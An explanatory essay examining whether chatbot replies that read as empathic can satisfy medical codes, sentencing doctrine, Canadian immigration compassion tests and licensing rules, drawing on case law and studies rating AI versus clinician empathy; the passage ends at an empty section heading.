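# Should empathy displayed by AI count toward human-judgment requirements?

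## What does it mean for an AI's empathy to count?

Human-judgment requirements are rules that reserve an act for humans, oblige a professional to treat people with compassion, or oblige a decision-maker to weigh a person's individual circumstances. Medicine, psychotherapy, criminal sentencing and data protection all have them. Legislators and professional bodies wrote many of these rules when no machine could produce a kind and fitting reply to a worried person. Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, now can. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, and in 13 of them outside raters scored a chatbot's written replies as more empathic than those of health professionals. This raises the question of whether such a reply can satisfy any part of a rule written with people in mind.

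Suppose a woman's routine blood test results reach her phone on a Friday evening, before her doctor has seen them. One line, a positive antibody test, is in red. She knows this can be an early sign of lupus, an autoimmune disease, but not that plenty of healthy people also test positive. She messages her doctor's office, which replies with one sentence offering an appointment in three weeks. She then pastes the results into a chatbot. It tells her that a red line with no explanation would frighten anyone, explains what the test measures and how often healthy people test positive, asks whether she has had joint pain or rashes, and lists questions to take to the appointment. After reading the reply, she is able to sleep that night. A note from her doctor would probably have been shorter and less warm.

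No such woman exists, but most of her story has happened to real patients. US federal law requires health organisations to release test results to patients immediately, and KFF Health News (2025) reported on a 76-year-old who put hers into Claude and, since it raised no alarm, felt no anxiety while she waited for her doctor. *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 19% of US adults said they use AI chatbots to interpret lab results or medical tests. The closest parallel is in *Doctors, This Is Why Our Patients Are Using ChatGPT* (2026), a New York Times essay by Helen Ouyang, an emergency physician. Several of her blood values had risen too high, and her doctor advised "continued diet and exercise" but would not discuss it further without another appointment. ChatGPT asked about her daily life, suggested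 a short walk straight after meals and kept encouraging her, and her numbers improved. She had also tried OpenEvidence, an AI tool for medical professionals, and found it cold, so the warmth seems to depend on how a particular system writes.

Most people may not be looking for comfort. PBS reported a Gallup survey in which about seven in ten recent users of AI for health research wanted quick answers or more information, or were curious. The woman in the story may have wanted only an explanation, but her case is hard because she also got comfort.

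Whether the chatbot helped her depends on what the test meant. If she is one of the healthy people who test positive, she had three better weeks because of it. If she has lupus, the same reply could harm her. *Beyond Bots* (2026) reports a physician's account of a patient who was falsely reassured by an AI's reading of her lab results. He later diagnosed lupus at an office visit and put the delay at six months. The AI had only the lab data and could not see how she presented in person. A healthy woman and a sick one would feel the same relief that Friday night, so her relief can't settle whether the reply served her well.

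Whether the reply fulfils her doctor's duty is a separate question. The doctor did not write it and may never learn of it. A kind neighbour who sat up with the woman would not normally fulfil that duty for the doctor, and it isn't obvious why a kind chatbot should. Still, part of the duty's purpose has been achieved, since the patient partly understands her result and did not spend the night alone with it.

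The doctor and the chatbot also differ in who is accountable if the reply is wrong. If the doctor had written the false reassurance, the woman could complain to a licensing board or sue. It is much less clear where she could take a complaint about the chatbot. She might blame the company that built it, the clinic whose three-week wait led her to use it, or herself.

These questions can have different answers partly because "count" has several meanings. In the strictest sense, a reply counts if it is the act the rule describes. In a looser sense, it counts if it serves the rule's purpose, whatever the wording. It may also count as a reason to change the rule, but that argument is for legislators and professional bodies and is not much use to a board that has to apply the rule today.

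Ouyang's case shows how much the senses of "count" can differ. Her doctor read the results and signed off on them, which satisfied any rule that a physician must review lab work but left the patient frustrated. ChatGPT satisfied no such rule, yet it did much of what one would hope the rule achieves. That alone doesn't show that the rule should change, because a rule can have purposes that a good reply doesn't serve. Dr. Schwamm, a physician, told The New York Times for *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) that AI can already outperform doctors at some tasks, but that with a serious diagnosis "you want to look someone in the eye" and explain that the patient has ten years to live, or six months. If he is right, compassion in medicine includes a person's presence, which a score for wording doesn't measure.

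### Empathy, compassion and judgment

Scholars disagree about what empathy is. The psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, today's research merges two traditions, one on how we know what is in other people's minds and one on why we care. Spaulding, Svetlova and Read's *The Nature of Empathy* lists several current meanings, including feeling what another person feels, feeling bad for someone's suffering, and merely understanding what someone feels.

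Empathy is often split into components. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) uses three: cognitive empathy is recognising what someone feels, emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is wanting to help. A friend of the woman with the red line might see that she is frightened, become frightened too, and want to help. Any of these can occur without the others. A con artist, for example, needs to recognise what a victim feels but does better without sharing the feeling or wanting to help.

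Medicine has its own usage. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, point out that the everyday definition includes both understanding and sharing a feeling, whereas health care writers since the 1950s and 1960s have increasingly meant understanding a patient's emotional experience, without sharing it, and communicating that understanding. A good deal hangs on the choice. On the everyday definition, a system that feels nothing cannot have empathy, and there is little left to argue about except whether it feels anything. On the clinical definition, the lack of a shared feeling disqualifies neither the chatbot nor the surgeon, and the argument moves to whether the system understands the patient. (Some clinical definitions also want the practitioner to show concern, which brings part of the difficulty back.)

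Displayed empathy means words or behaviour that a recipient or observer reads as understanding and care, whatever lies behind them. The term is useful because it is so hard to establish what lies behind a reply. Human clinicians display empathy too. *Teaching empathy and compassion to healthcare providers in palliative care* lists a behavioural component of empathy, the ability to communicate one's understanding to the patient, alongside the affective and cognitive ones. Rating studies also measure displayed empathy, which readers can judge without knowing whether the author is a person or an AI. Festor and colleagues, for example, asked participants how far they agreed that "the author seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee".

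Compassion requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a philosophical usage in which compassion is a form of sympathy, meaning sorrow or concern for someone in distress, that applies only to serious misfortune. We may sympathise with someone who has a paper cut, but we don't feel compassion for them. *Compassion in healthcare* (Malenfant, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) reports definitions that also include action. Earlier researchers drew these from palliative care patients and from their clinicians, and both describe a virtuous response to suffering "through relational understanding and action".

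Both parts of that phrase matter in the woman's case. Action would include bringing the appointment forward or ordering a second test, and her chatbot could do neither. The word "virtuous" is awkward for a machine because virtue normally belongs to a character with motives. But the word is just as awkward for a tired doctor who says the right things out of habit, so a definition that excludes the chatbot on this ground may also exclude the doctor.

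Judgment requires both weighing a particular case and reaching a decision about it. Laboratory software that prints every value above a cutoff in red makes a decision without weighing anything about the patient. A friend who listens for an hour may weigh a great deal and decide nothing. The doctor exercises judgment when she considers this patient's age, family history and vague complaints about her hands, and decides to see her on Monday. None of this requires warmth, and a curt doctor may judge very well. The possibility of warmth without judgment is more troubling. The chatbot's gentle reply works like a decision that the woman can safely wait, and its tone gives her no way to tell how much weighing went into it.

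### How a language model writes a comforting reply

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Developers first train it on a vast amount of mostly human writing, including fiction, news, conversations and forum posts. Frightened people write differently from calm ones, and other people answer them differently, so a model that learns those patterns predicts better. Developers then train it further to respond as a helpful assistant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, likens this assistant to a character the model is writing about, as a novelist would. When the woman pastes in her results, the model predicts what such a character would plausibly say, adding each word to the text before predicting the next,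 until the reply is complete.

AI's empathic replies follow a fairly regular pattern. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human answers to people seeking support on Reddit, labelling each phrase by its function. The AI answers tended to open by restating the person's situation and reassuring them that the feeling was normal, sometimes with an "I'm so sorry to hear that", and then to move into advice and information. One such template fitted 83–90% of the answers from three models, compared with about 40% of the human answers. In a second sample, with newer models and more posts, it fitted 60–83% of the answers from three models and about 6% of the human ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may vary more. The reply to the woman with the red line roughly follows the template, except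 that it asks her a question, which the models in the first sample seldom did.

None of this settles whether an AI feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and change what it writes, but they do not infer any experience from them. One of these patterns, "loving", was active just before the model's replies to all twelve emotionally loaded test messages. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, doubt that such patterns amount to emotion even in a purely functional sense, though this is still disputed.

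### Three kinds of rule

Human-judgment requirements differ in what they fix, and it is useful to have a label for each kind.

- An identity rule fixes who must do the act. Under a 2025 Illinois law, with some exemptions, only a licensed professional may provide psychotherapy to the public.
- A conduct rule fixes how a professional must behave. The first principle of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, which Sinclair and colleagues (2016), in *Compassion*, quote, commits physicians to competent care "with compassion and respect for human dignity and rights".
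- A consideration rule fixes what the decision-maker must weigh. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a mandatory death penalty partly because it left no room to consider the individual defendant's character and record.

How much a comforting reply matters depends on the kind of requirement. Under an identity rule, which specifies who must do the job, the quality of the reply seems irrelevant. A cold but licensed therapist satisfies the Illinois requirement, while a gentle chatbot does not. That leaves open why legislators wanted a licensed human, and whether their reasons still hold if an unlicensed system does some parts of the job well.

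A conduct rule is more relevant, because it governs behaviour itself. But the medical code binds physicians, so a chatbot's kindness can help a physician comply only if it somehow counts as her conduct, and it is unclear when it would, if ever. It is also unclear whether compassion is a way of behaving or a state that the behaviour expresses. If a physician can comply by acting kindly while feeling nothing, a chatbot's lack of feeling is a weaker objection than it first appears. Otherwise, many physicians must regularly breach the code without their patients knowing.

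These kinds of rule can also overlap. Malenfant and colleagues quote the Canadian Medical Association's description of a compassionate physician as one who, among other things, "seeks to understand the unique circumstances of each patient". This is a conduct rule that includes a consideration rule, so a reply might be kind but take poor account of the patient's circumstances.

Under a consideration rule, displayed empathy is at best evidence of consideration. A judge can write movingly about a defendant's childhood and give it no weight, or mention it in half a sentence and give it great weight. A chatbot's restatement of someone's situation shows that the details made it into the text, but not that they could have changed the result. In the woman's case, we would want to know whether the chatbot's advice would have been different if she had told it that her joints had been hurting since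 the spring.

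## Which laws and professional codes ask for compassion or human judgment?

Conduct rules come closest to describing what a comforting reply does, and the one for doctors in the United Kingdom is unusually detailed. Paragraph 23 of the General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* requires registered doctors to treat patients "with kindness, courtesy and respect". They must communicate sensitively, especially about a distressing prognosis, and listen to patients and acknowledge their concerns. They must also try not to assume what will matter to a patient, and be willing to explain the reasons for the options they offer. The code requires them to recognise that patients may be vulnerable even if they don't seem so, and to be alert to pain and distress and take steps to relieve them "whether or not a cure may be possible". Kindness doesn't mean agreeing to every request or withholding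 upsetting news.

None of the six parts mentions the doctor's feelings, and a doctor who shares none of a patient's fear could meet them all. A well-worded reply can be sensitive and acknowledge a concern, but a doctor has to notice distress before she can respond to it, and relieving it may take a prescription or a phone call. The paragraph covers cognitive empathy and something close to motivational empathy, but not emotional empathy. The chatbot that answered the woman with the red line did well on the first two parts but could do little about the last.

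Under paragraph 37, doctors must be "considerate and compassionate to those close to a patient". The council's introduction to the same part of the code also speaks of treating patients with compassion, so the council probably did not mean to reserve compassion for relatives. According to Londonwide LMCs' *Good medical practice 2024 summary*, written for London's family doctors, "must" marks a legal or ethical duty that a doctor has to meet or be able to justify not meeting.

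The first of the American Medical Association's *Principles of Medical Ethics* requires a physician to be "dedicated to providing competent medical care, with compassion". The grammar leaves unclear whether "compassion" describes the care or the physician. The preamble supports the first reading, since it calls the principles "standards of conduct" that define "honorable behavior". But dedication is a commitment, and it would be strange to call a physician dedicated if they acted kindly but cared nothing for their patients.

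UK nurses have the plainest rule. The first duty in the Nursing and Midwifery Council's *Professional standards of practice and behaviour for nurses, midwives and nursing associates* is to "treat people with kindness, respect and compassion". Morgan (2023), in *Small acts of kindness matter more than ever*, recalls that the word "kindness" was not in the code when she qualified as a nurse in 2005 and was added in the 2008 revision. She describes kindness as one of the first characteristics nurses learn they must "display". That verb is hers, but it fits how teachers and examiners treat the duty.

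### How examiners and regulators check for kindness

Medical schools usually test these skills with acted consultations. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, a student goes through a series of short staged encounters, many with an actor playing a patient. One actor may play a patient who has just learned that a scan shows cancer, and another a patient who is angry about a delay. An examiner watches and marks what the student says and does. The General Medical Council's test for many doctors who qualified abroad ends with an OSCE, and interpersonal skills are one of the areas marked.

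When a candidate gives bad news to an actor playing a cancer patient, the examiner can see whether the candidate asked what the patient already knew, or stopped talking after giving the news, but not what the candidate felt. Feeling would be slightly out of place anyway, because everyone knows the actor doesn't have cancer. So candidates earn marks for displaying empathy, and could pass on technique alone.

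An examiner treats a few minutes of behaviour as a sample of how a candidate will behave for decades, mostly unobserved, so the exam doesn't show that the codes require only a display. Similarly, a driving examiner scores only what she can see, but the duty to drive carefully continues after the test. A developer could reply that thousands of a chatbot's answers make a much larger sample than one exam. That's true, but those answers only show what the system writes to people who describe their worries, and a doctor also has to notice when a patient who says she is fine is not.

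Disciplinary decisions also depend on behaviour. In slides about its standards, the General Medical Council (2025) explains that "not every departure from them will be considered serious", so a brusque consultation can fall short of paragraph 23 without putting a doctor's registration at risk. When a case does go further, the panel has records, letters and witnesses, which mostly show what the doctor said and did. It would be odd for a panel to excuse cruelty because the doctor cared deeply, or to discipline a doctor for feeling nothing when she had treated every patient kindly.

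Under a conduct rule, an AI's lack of feeling matters less than who has the duty. Paragraph 23 applies to registered people, so a chatbot can neither comply with it nor breach it.

### Mercy and sympathy in capital sentencing

Consideration rules in American death-penalty law grew out of two Supreme Court decisions that rejected opposite approaches to sentencing. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Court ruled against letting juries choose between life and death without any standards. North Carolina responded by making the death sentence mandatory for first-degree murder, and the Court struck down that law in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976).

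Three justices, Stewart, Powell and Stevens, wrote the main opinion. They found that American society had turned against automatic death sentences, and that juries had long refused to convict plainly guilty defendants when a conviction meant death. North Carolina's law therefore didn't get rid of unguided discretion, because a jury could still spare a defendant by acquitting, with no standards to follow and no court able to review the decision. The justices also objected that the law left no room for "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind", and treated defendants as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass".

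This passage is the best-known mention of compassion in American sentencing law. It requires the sentencing process to leave room for reasons for mercy, but the sentencer need not feel compassion, or grant mercy after weighing those reasons. The three justices also limited the constitutional rule to capital cases. Elsewhere, they wrote, fitting the sentence to the individual generally reflects "enlightened policy".

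*California v. Brown* (1987) concerned whether jurors may use their feelings when they weigh those reasons. A California jury had convicted Albert Brown of raping and murdering a 15-year-old girl. At sentencing, relatives described him as a peaceful man, a psychiatrist traced the killing to shame and fear, and Brown asked for mercy. The judge then warned the jurors not to base their decision on "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice" or what the public thought or felt. California's highest court overturned the death sentence because the instruction could steer jurors away from sympathetic evidence that they had a duty to consider.

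The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that a sensible juror would take "mere sympathy" to mean sympathy with no basis in the evidence, and that no juror who had just heard three days of testimony would think the judge had told them to ignore it. He added that emotion not based on the evidence is more likely to hurt a capital defendant than to help him, and that keeping jurors to the evidence lets other courts review the sentence.

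Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought jurors would take the instruction to forbid sympathy, the very response that evidence about a hard life "is designed to elicit". He also pointed out that if "mere" separates acceptable sympathy from the unacceptable kind, it must do the same for every other word on the list, including prejudice, and nobody believes evidence can make prejudice acceptable.

The justices agreed that a jury must be able to weigh a defendant's background, but disagreed about whether sympathy should be part of that weighing. Justice O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, made the clearest case for reasoning. She wrote that a sentence should be a "reasoned moral response" to the defendant's background, character and crime. On her account, jurors do their job by weighing the evidence, whether or not it moves them. But she warned that instructions against emotion may mislead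 jurors into ignoring the evidence that provoked it, and she wanted the California court to check whether that had happened in Brown's case. Her phrase also leaves open who is capable of a moral response, a question close to the one in *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), which concerned jurors' sense of responsibility for a death sentence.

### Compassion as a legal test in Canada

Canadian immigration law goes further and makes compassion the test. Section 25(1) of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act lets the immigration minister, in practice through officers, exempt a foreign national from the ordinary requirements if the minister believes "humanitarian and compassionate considerations" justify it. For years, officers applied a guideline that required applicants to show "unusual and undeserved or disproportionate hardship".

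The Supreme Court of Canada loosened the hardship test in *Kanthasamy* (2015), which concerned a young man from Sri Lanka who had applied one day before he turned 18. The officer had measured each of his circumstances separately against the guideline. The majority held that she should have asked whether the evidence as a whole justified relief in light of the provision's humanitarian purpose. It drew on *Chirwa*, a 1970 immigration appeal that, as quoted in Canadian Lawyer, defined compassionate factors as established facts that would excite in a reasonable person "a desire to relieve the misfortunes of another", so long as the misfortunes warrant relief. Two judges dissented. They accepted that the hardship test could be too narrow, but feared that the majority's approach would weaken it, and thought that sympathetic circumstances alone should not be enough.

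The *Chirwa* test describes motivational empathy, the wish to help, in an imagined reasonable person. An officer can therefore ask what that person would want without wanting it herself. Software could in principle attempt the same question, but the reasonable person is partly an ideal, so a forecast of how most people would react might give the wrong answer.

Some judges have demanded more from officers personally. In *Damte* (2011), the Federal Court of Canada considered the case of an Ethiopian woman who had survived torture and had lived inside a church for two years to avoid removal. Justice Campbell wrote that a decision-maker must "apparently, and actually, apply compassion", asking "how would I feel if I were her or him?" and engaging the heart as well as the analytical mind. An AI or an official that merely sounded compassionate would fail that standard. However, Campbell stated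 that these remarks were not part of his reasons for setting the refusal aside. He relied instead on the officer's errors about the evidence. For example, a psychiatrist had predicted that returning to Ethiopia would be "devastating", which the officer reported as "difficult". The officer also found mental health care reasonably available in a country with about 22 psychiatrists for 80 million people.

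After *Kanthasamy*, compassion became a ground for courts' decisions rather than something they mentioned in closing remarks. *Through the lens of compassion* (Poulton, 2018) describes *Apura*, the case of a caregiver who had lost her job and her home in Canada while supporting a husband and three daughters in rural poverty in the Philippines. The officer noted these facts, found nothing exceptional in them and refused her application. The court overturned the decision because the officer had given too little consideration to the provision's purpose.

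Two rulings from July 2025 bear most directly on displayed empathy, because an officer expressed sympathy in each case. Ronica Blugh came to Canada as a teenager after her father repeatedly raped her. The officer called this very unfortunate and acknowledged with sympathy how it had affected her. But the officer also wrote that she "chose to come to Canada to visit", and counted her years without legal status heavily against her without considering whether the trauma explained them. The Federal Court of Canada (2025) set the refusal aside, in part because the analysis did not reflect a "compassionate mindset". Justice Gascon added that *Kanthasamy* does not oblige officers to approve any particular application.

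Lily Camero, a caregiver who had lived in Canada for about 16 years, had cancer surgery, lost the sight in one eye, and stayed in a shelter after losing work in the pandemic. The immigration officer who refused her application wrote that they "sympathize" with the effect on her earnings and housing, but counted her reliance on shelters against her. The Federal Court of Canada (2025) found a "lack of empathy or compassion" in the officer's approach and held that this alone made the refusal unreasonable.

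In both cases the decision failed despite its kind words, because the judges looked at how the facts had been weighed. This is strong evidence that displayed empathy does not satisfy a consideration rule. But a court reviewing such a refusal infers the officer's mindset from the written reasons, and has no better access to what the officer felt than a reader has to what lies behind a chatbot's reply. A colder officer who connected Blugh's silence to her trauma, and weighed it accordingly, would probably have fared better.

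### Refusals prepared with software

Canadian courts have also heard challenges to the use of software in immigration decisions, mostly about work and study permits, where compassion isn't the test. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, wanted to open an elevator installation business. When an officer refused him a work permit, he argued that artificial intelligence had produced the decision through a program called Chinook. The Federal Court of Canada (2023) dismissed the case. Justice Brown accepted that software had assembled material for the decision, but found that a visa officer had made it. He held that the court must judge a decision by whether it is reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

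These two reasons are in some tension, because if only the quality of a decision matters, it shouldn't matter that an officer made it. Brown relied on both and didn't have to choose between them, so the ruling doesn't settle how a court would treat a well-reasoned refusal made by software alone. In *AI and accountability*, an immigration lawyer's survey, Karas (2026) reads *Haghshenas* as depending on whether a human officer ultimately exercised the authority. That reading is plausible, though an officer did exercise it in this case.

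It was also a mild test, because the immigration department describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool that displays files and neither makes nor recommends decisions, as Karas and Asadi (2026) report in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. In a written answer to Parliament, which openparliament.ca (2024) reproduces, the government said that none of its automated tools could refuse an application or recommend a refusal, and that officers made every final decision to refuse. The department does use machine learning, though, to pick out simple, low-risk files for faster review by an officer, according to Digital Watch's *Canada's IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services*.

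Later applicants had more success challenging officers' reasons than challenging the software. In *Khosravi* (2023), as Karas and Asadi recount, an applicant had explained her study plan and change of career in some detail, and the officer's reasons barely responded. The judge set the refusal aside without finding that Chinook had caused the error, but warned that a tool which gives an officer a truncated view of a file may lead to an unreasonable decision. *Mehrara* (2024) ended in much the same way. Applicants may struggle to prove more than flawed reasons. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, *Mehrara* entitles them to know "not much at all" about the technology. Judges in these cases can check from the written reasons whether somebody weighed the facts, but they largely depend on the government's account of who did.

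### Licences and other identity rules

Section 25(1) contains an identity rule, which requires the minister, or an officer acting for the minister, to hold the opinion. Licensing laws do this on a larger scale. In a typical American state, the legislature defines the practice of medicine, forbids it to anyone without a licence, lists some exceptions and sets up a board. The board admits people who have the required degree and have passed the examinations, and it can later suspend or remove them. The Illinois therapy law takes the same approach to psychotherapy. British law relies more on protecting titles and reserving certain functions for registered doctors, so an unregistered person may generally give health advice but may not pose as a registered doctor.

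A licensing law determines whom a profession's conduct rules bind, because a board can enforce a duty of kindness only against people it has licensed. The law itself sets no standard of warmth. Other rules require a human without naming a profession. European data-protection law requires real human influence over certain decisions, and some lawyers think the right to a fair tribunal presupposes a human judge.

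### Feeling, behaviour, reasoning or a person

Among all these texts, only Campbell's remarks in *Damte* plainly call for a feeling, and they do not bind other judges. "Compassion" in the medical and nursing codes may imply one, depending on how it is defined. It is harder to tell whether the texts require a human. "You must", "a physician shall" and "the Minister is of the opinion" all refer to a person, but the drafters had no reason to consider an alternative, so the wording alone can't show whether they were requiring a human or only assuming one. Only the licensing laws are mainly concerned with who does the work.

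| Rule | Key words | What the words ask for |
|---|---|---|
| General Medical Council, paragraph 23 | "kindness, courtesy and respect" | Behaviour, including attention to the patient |
| General Medical Council, paragraph 37 | "considerate and compassionate" | Behaviour, possibly a feeling |
| American Medical Association, first principle | "dedicated", "with compassion" | Behaviour and commitment, possibly a feeling |
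| Nursing and Midwifery Council, first duty | "kindness, respect and compassion" | Behaviour, possibly a feeling |
| *Woodson v. North Carolina* | "compassionate or mitigating factors" | A way of reasoning that leaves room for mercy |
| *California v. Brown* | not "mere" sympathy | A way of reasoning tied to the evidence |
| Section 25(1) after *Kanthasamy* | "humanitarian and compassionate considerations" | A way of reasoning, by the minister or an officer |
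| *Damte*, closing remarks | "apparently, and actually, apply compassion" | A feeling as well as reasoning |
| Licensing laws | only a licence holder may practise | A person |

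## Do AI replies show more empathy than clinicians' replies?

Conduct rules mostly set requirements for behaviour, which researchers can score. Raters comparing written replies usually see more empathy in the AI's than in the clinicians'. But the best evidence from live consultations suggests that clinicians show more empathy than AI. It is unclear whether kinder-sounding replies improve patients' health.

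In the best-known comparison, from 2023, John Ayers and colleagues collected health questions that physicians had answered on Reddit, a public forum, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Clinicians then rated both sets of replies for "the empathy or bedside manner provided", without knowing which were which. They judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathic, against 4.6% of the physicians', according to a review by Howcroft and colleagues. The physicians were writing to strangers on a forum rather than to patients they knew.

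### What the pooled figures mean

Of the 15 studies in the review, only two did not find the AI more empathic, and both concerned dermatology. In one, physicians rated dermatologists' replies as more empathic than ChatGPT's. Other raters also favored the dermatologists, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the other study, researchers counted phrases that expressed appreciation, acknowledgment or compassion. The clinicians used more of these phrases in total, but the AI, Google's Med-PaLM 2, used more of the compassionate ones. Its developers had not prompted it to write empathically.

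Howcroft and colleagues could combine data from 13 studies, including one of the two in dermatology. They found a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in the AI's favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which allows researchers to combine studies that used different scales.

If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a difference of 0.87 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen clinician's reply about 73% of the time. The gap between two such scores averages 0.87 standard deviations, and because both scores vary, its own standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, times that of either group. Zero is therefore 0.87 ÷ 1.41 = 0.62 standard deviations below the average gap, and about 73% of a bell curve lies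 above that point. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 65% to 80%. These percentages are idealised, because real raters using a five-point scale would also produce many ties.

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed comparisons between AI and human writers in general, not only clinicians. Gueorguieva and colleagues report its pooled effect size as 0.54, based on 19 effect sizes that all favoured the AI. Dividing by 1.41 gives 0.38, which corresponds to a win rate of about 65% for the AI. This gap is smaller than the one with clinicians, possibly because people who write replies for a psychology experiment are usually trying to comfort someone, whereas a clinician may only be trying to answer the question.

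The same calculation shows how much the individual studies in the clinical review differ.

| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | Chance that the AI's reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions, GPT-3.5 | −0.99 | 24% |
| Neurology emails, GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Messages to an internal medicine clinic, GPT-4 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Ong and colleagues, pooled | 0.54 | 65% |
| Howcroft and colleagues, pooled | 0.87 | 73% |
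| Blood-test questions on Reddit, GPT-4 | 1.44 | 85% |
| Ayers and colleagues, Reddit, GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
| Patient complaints, GPT-4 | 2.08 | 93% |

In the clinical review, I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97%. In the nine GPT-4 studies, the average gap was 1.03, but the true gap seems to vary between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.44. If the true gaps follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 0.2 and 1.9. A clinic could not tell from the average whether its own patients would see a small difference or a very large one.

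Other reviews don't resolve this. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) found AI ahead in five of six direct comparisons and a pooled difference of 1.02 from four studies. But it covers some of the same research, including the Ayers study, so it is only partial confirmation. *Large language models versus healthcare professionals in providing medical information* (Jacobs, Oosterhoff and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results. It cites one study in which clinicians scored higher on empathy, two in which ChatGPT did, and one in which the scores varied between English and Italian.

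### What the raters were rating

The raters in the 15 studies were all observers who had not asked the questions themselves. Some were clinicians, some were laypeople or students, and some were patients with the same illness as the person who had asked. These groups did not always agree. In a study of questions about lupus, rheumatologists reading in Chinese rated GPT-4's replies as more empathic than other rheumatologists' replies, but patients saw no significant difference. In English, patients rated GPT-4's replies well above the rheumatologists' replies, while the specialists saw little difference.

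Another weakness is that 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, usually a single question. Raters in one study scored how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was, those in another scored its compassion, and those in a third used a scale from a detached tone to one that strongly connects. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis criticizes such research for lumping different things together. He wants researchers to state whether a message shows understanding, compassion or something else. When Festor and colleagues separated the components, readers rated AI relationship advice higher on cognitive and motivational empathy, but not consistently higher on emotional empathy.

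The one study with a validated scale compared ChatGPT with neurologists. Patients scored the replies on ten items, for a total between 10 and 50, and ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher. This is the smallest advantage for AI in the table, which gives some reason to suspect that rating empathy with a single question exaggerates the gap. But it may be a coincidence, since the study used only four emails and an older model.

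Howcroft and colleagues rated the risk of bias as serious in six studies and moderate in the other nine. Some of the six used Reddit, where people often post because they can't get timely care. In others, a human expert checked the chatbot's replies and blocked unsafe ones, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result was due to the chatbot. The models may also have been trained on some of the forum posts, though the reviewers think this mattered little.

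Clinicians were answering their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two of the studies. In one, which tested AI drafts for clinicians at an internal medicine practice, GPT-4 led by 0.48. In the other, one of the dermatology studies, GPT-3.5 trailed by 0.99. These studies are the closest to the situation of the woman and her doctor, but two studies can't settle much, and their results conflict.

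All of these comparisons used text, and the pooled result comes entirely from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. GPT-4's advantage was larger than GPT-3.5's, but the difference could be due to chance. Newer models may well score higher in writing, but that would not address the other weaknesses, such as the use of observers rather than patients to rate the replies.

### A well-liked template

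Longer replies tend to get higher empathy scores. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than those of surgeons and other staff, but its brief replies did not differ significantly from theirs. Clinicians' replies may therefore score lower partly because they are shorter.

Length doesn't fully explain AI's higher empathy ratings. Gueorguieva and colleagues paid people with psychology degrees or similar training to answer posts from people seeking support, and asked them to write as a close friend would. Their replies averaged 234 words, and readers gave them 3.71 out of 5 for empathy. Replies from Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 147 words and scored 4.14. The other two models scored 4.18 and 4.20.

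The researchers suggest that the models score well because they follow the template described earlier, which moves from restating and reassurance to advice. To find it, they sorted phrases into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling or describing a similar experience of one's own, and gave each tactic a letter, so that every reply became a string such as PVPVAI. They looked for recurring patterns in the strings from one sample, then tested the resulting template on a second. When an AI reply fit the template, the template accounted for most of its content.

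None of the replies from the three models in the first sample mentioned a similar personal experience, which would have been false. About 17% of the psychology-trained writers mentioned one, as did 68% of the Reddit users in the second sample. None of GPT-4 Turbo's replies included an offer to do something for the person.

The evidence from the second sample is a little weaker, because another language model did the labelling and its labels agreed only moderately with the human coders'. But the gap between AI and human replies in that sample was so large that labelling errors are unlikely to explain it.

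If most AI replies follow one template, an empathy rating partly measures how much readers like the template. Each reader in the study rated only four to eight replies, from a mix of human and AI writers, so they had little chance to notice the repetition. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice it after several interactions. A patient with a chronic illness who reads her fortieth "that sounds really hard" might rate it lower than an observer who reads it once. The study didn't test this, because no rater was in her position.

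The template still has value. Clinicians also learn formulas, and examiners in staged consultations reward candidates for using them. The psychologist Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that AI "has learned all the right things to say". His colleague Mark Thornton compares the process to averaging many people's guesses of a cow's weight, which cancels out individual mistakes. On this view, a chatbot's reply is something like the average of many human attempts at comfort, which would explain why it beats most single attempts.

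A typical reply can still be wrong for a particular person. Validation is part of the template, and Ong warns that validating language could be very harmful in the wrong context, such as with someone considering suicide. Someone rating the wording wouldn't notice the problem unless they also knew what the person needed. Similarly, observers might give the chatbot's reply about the woman's blood test the highest rating for empathy whether or not she has lupus.

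### Are doctors becoming robots?

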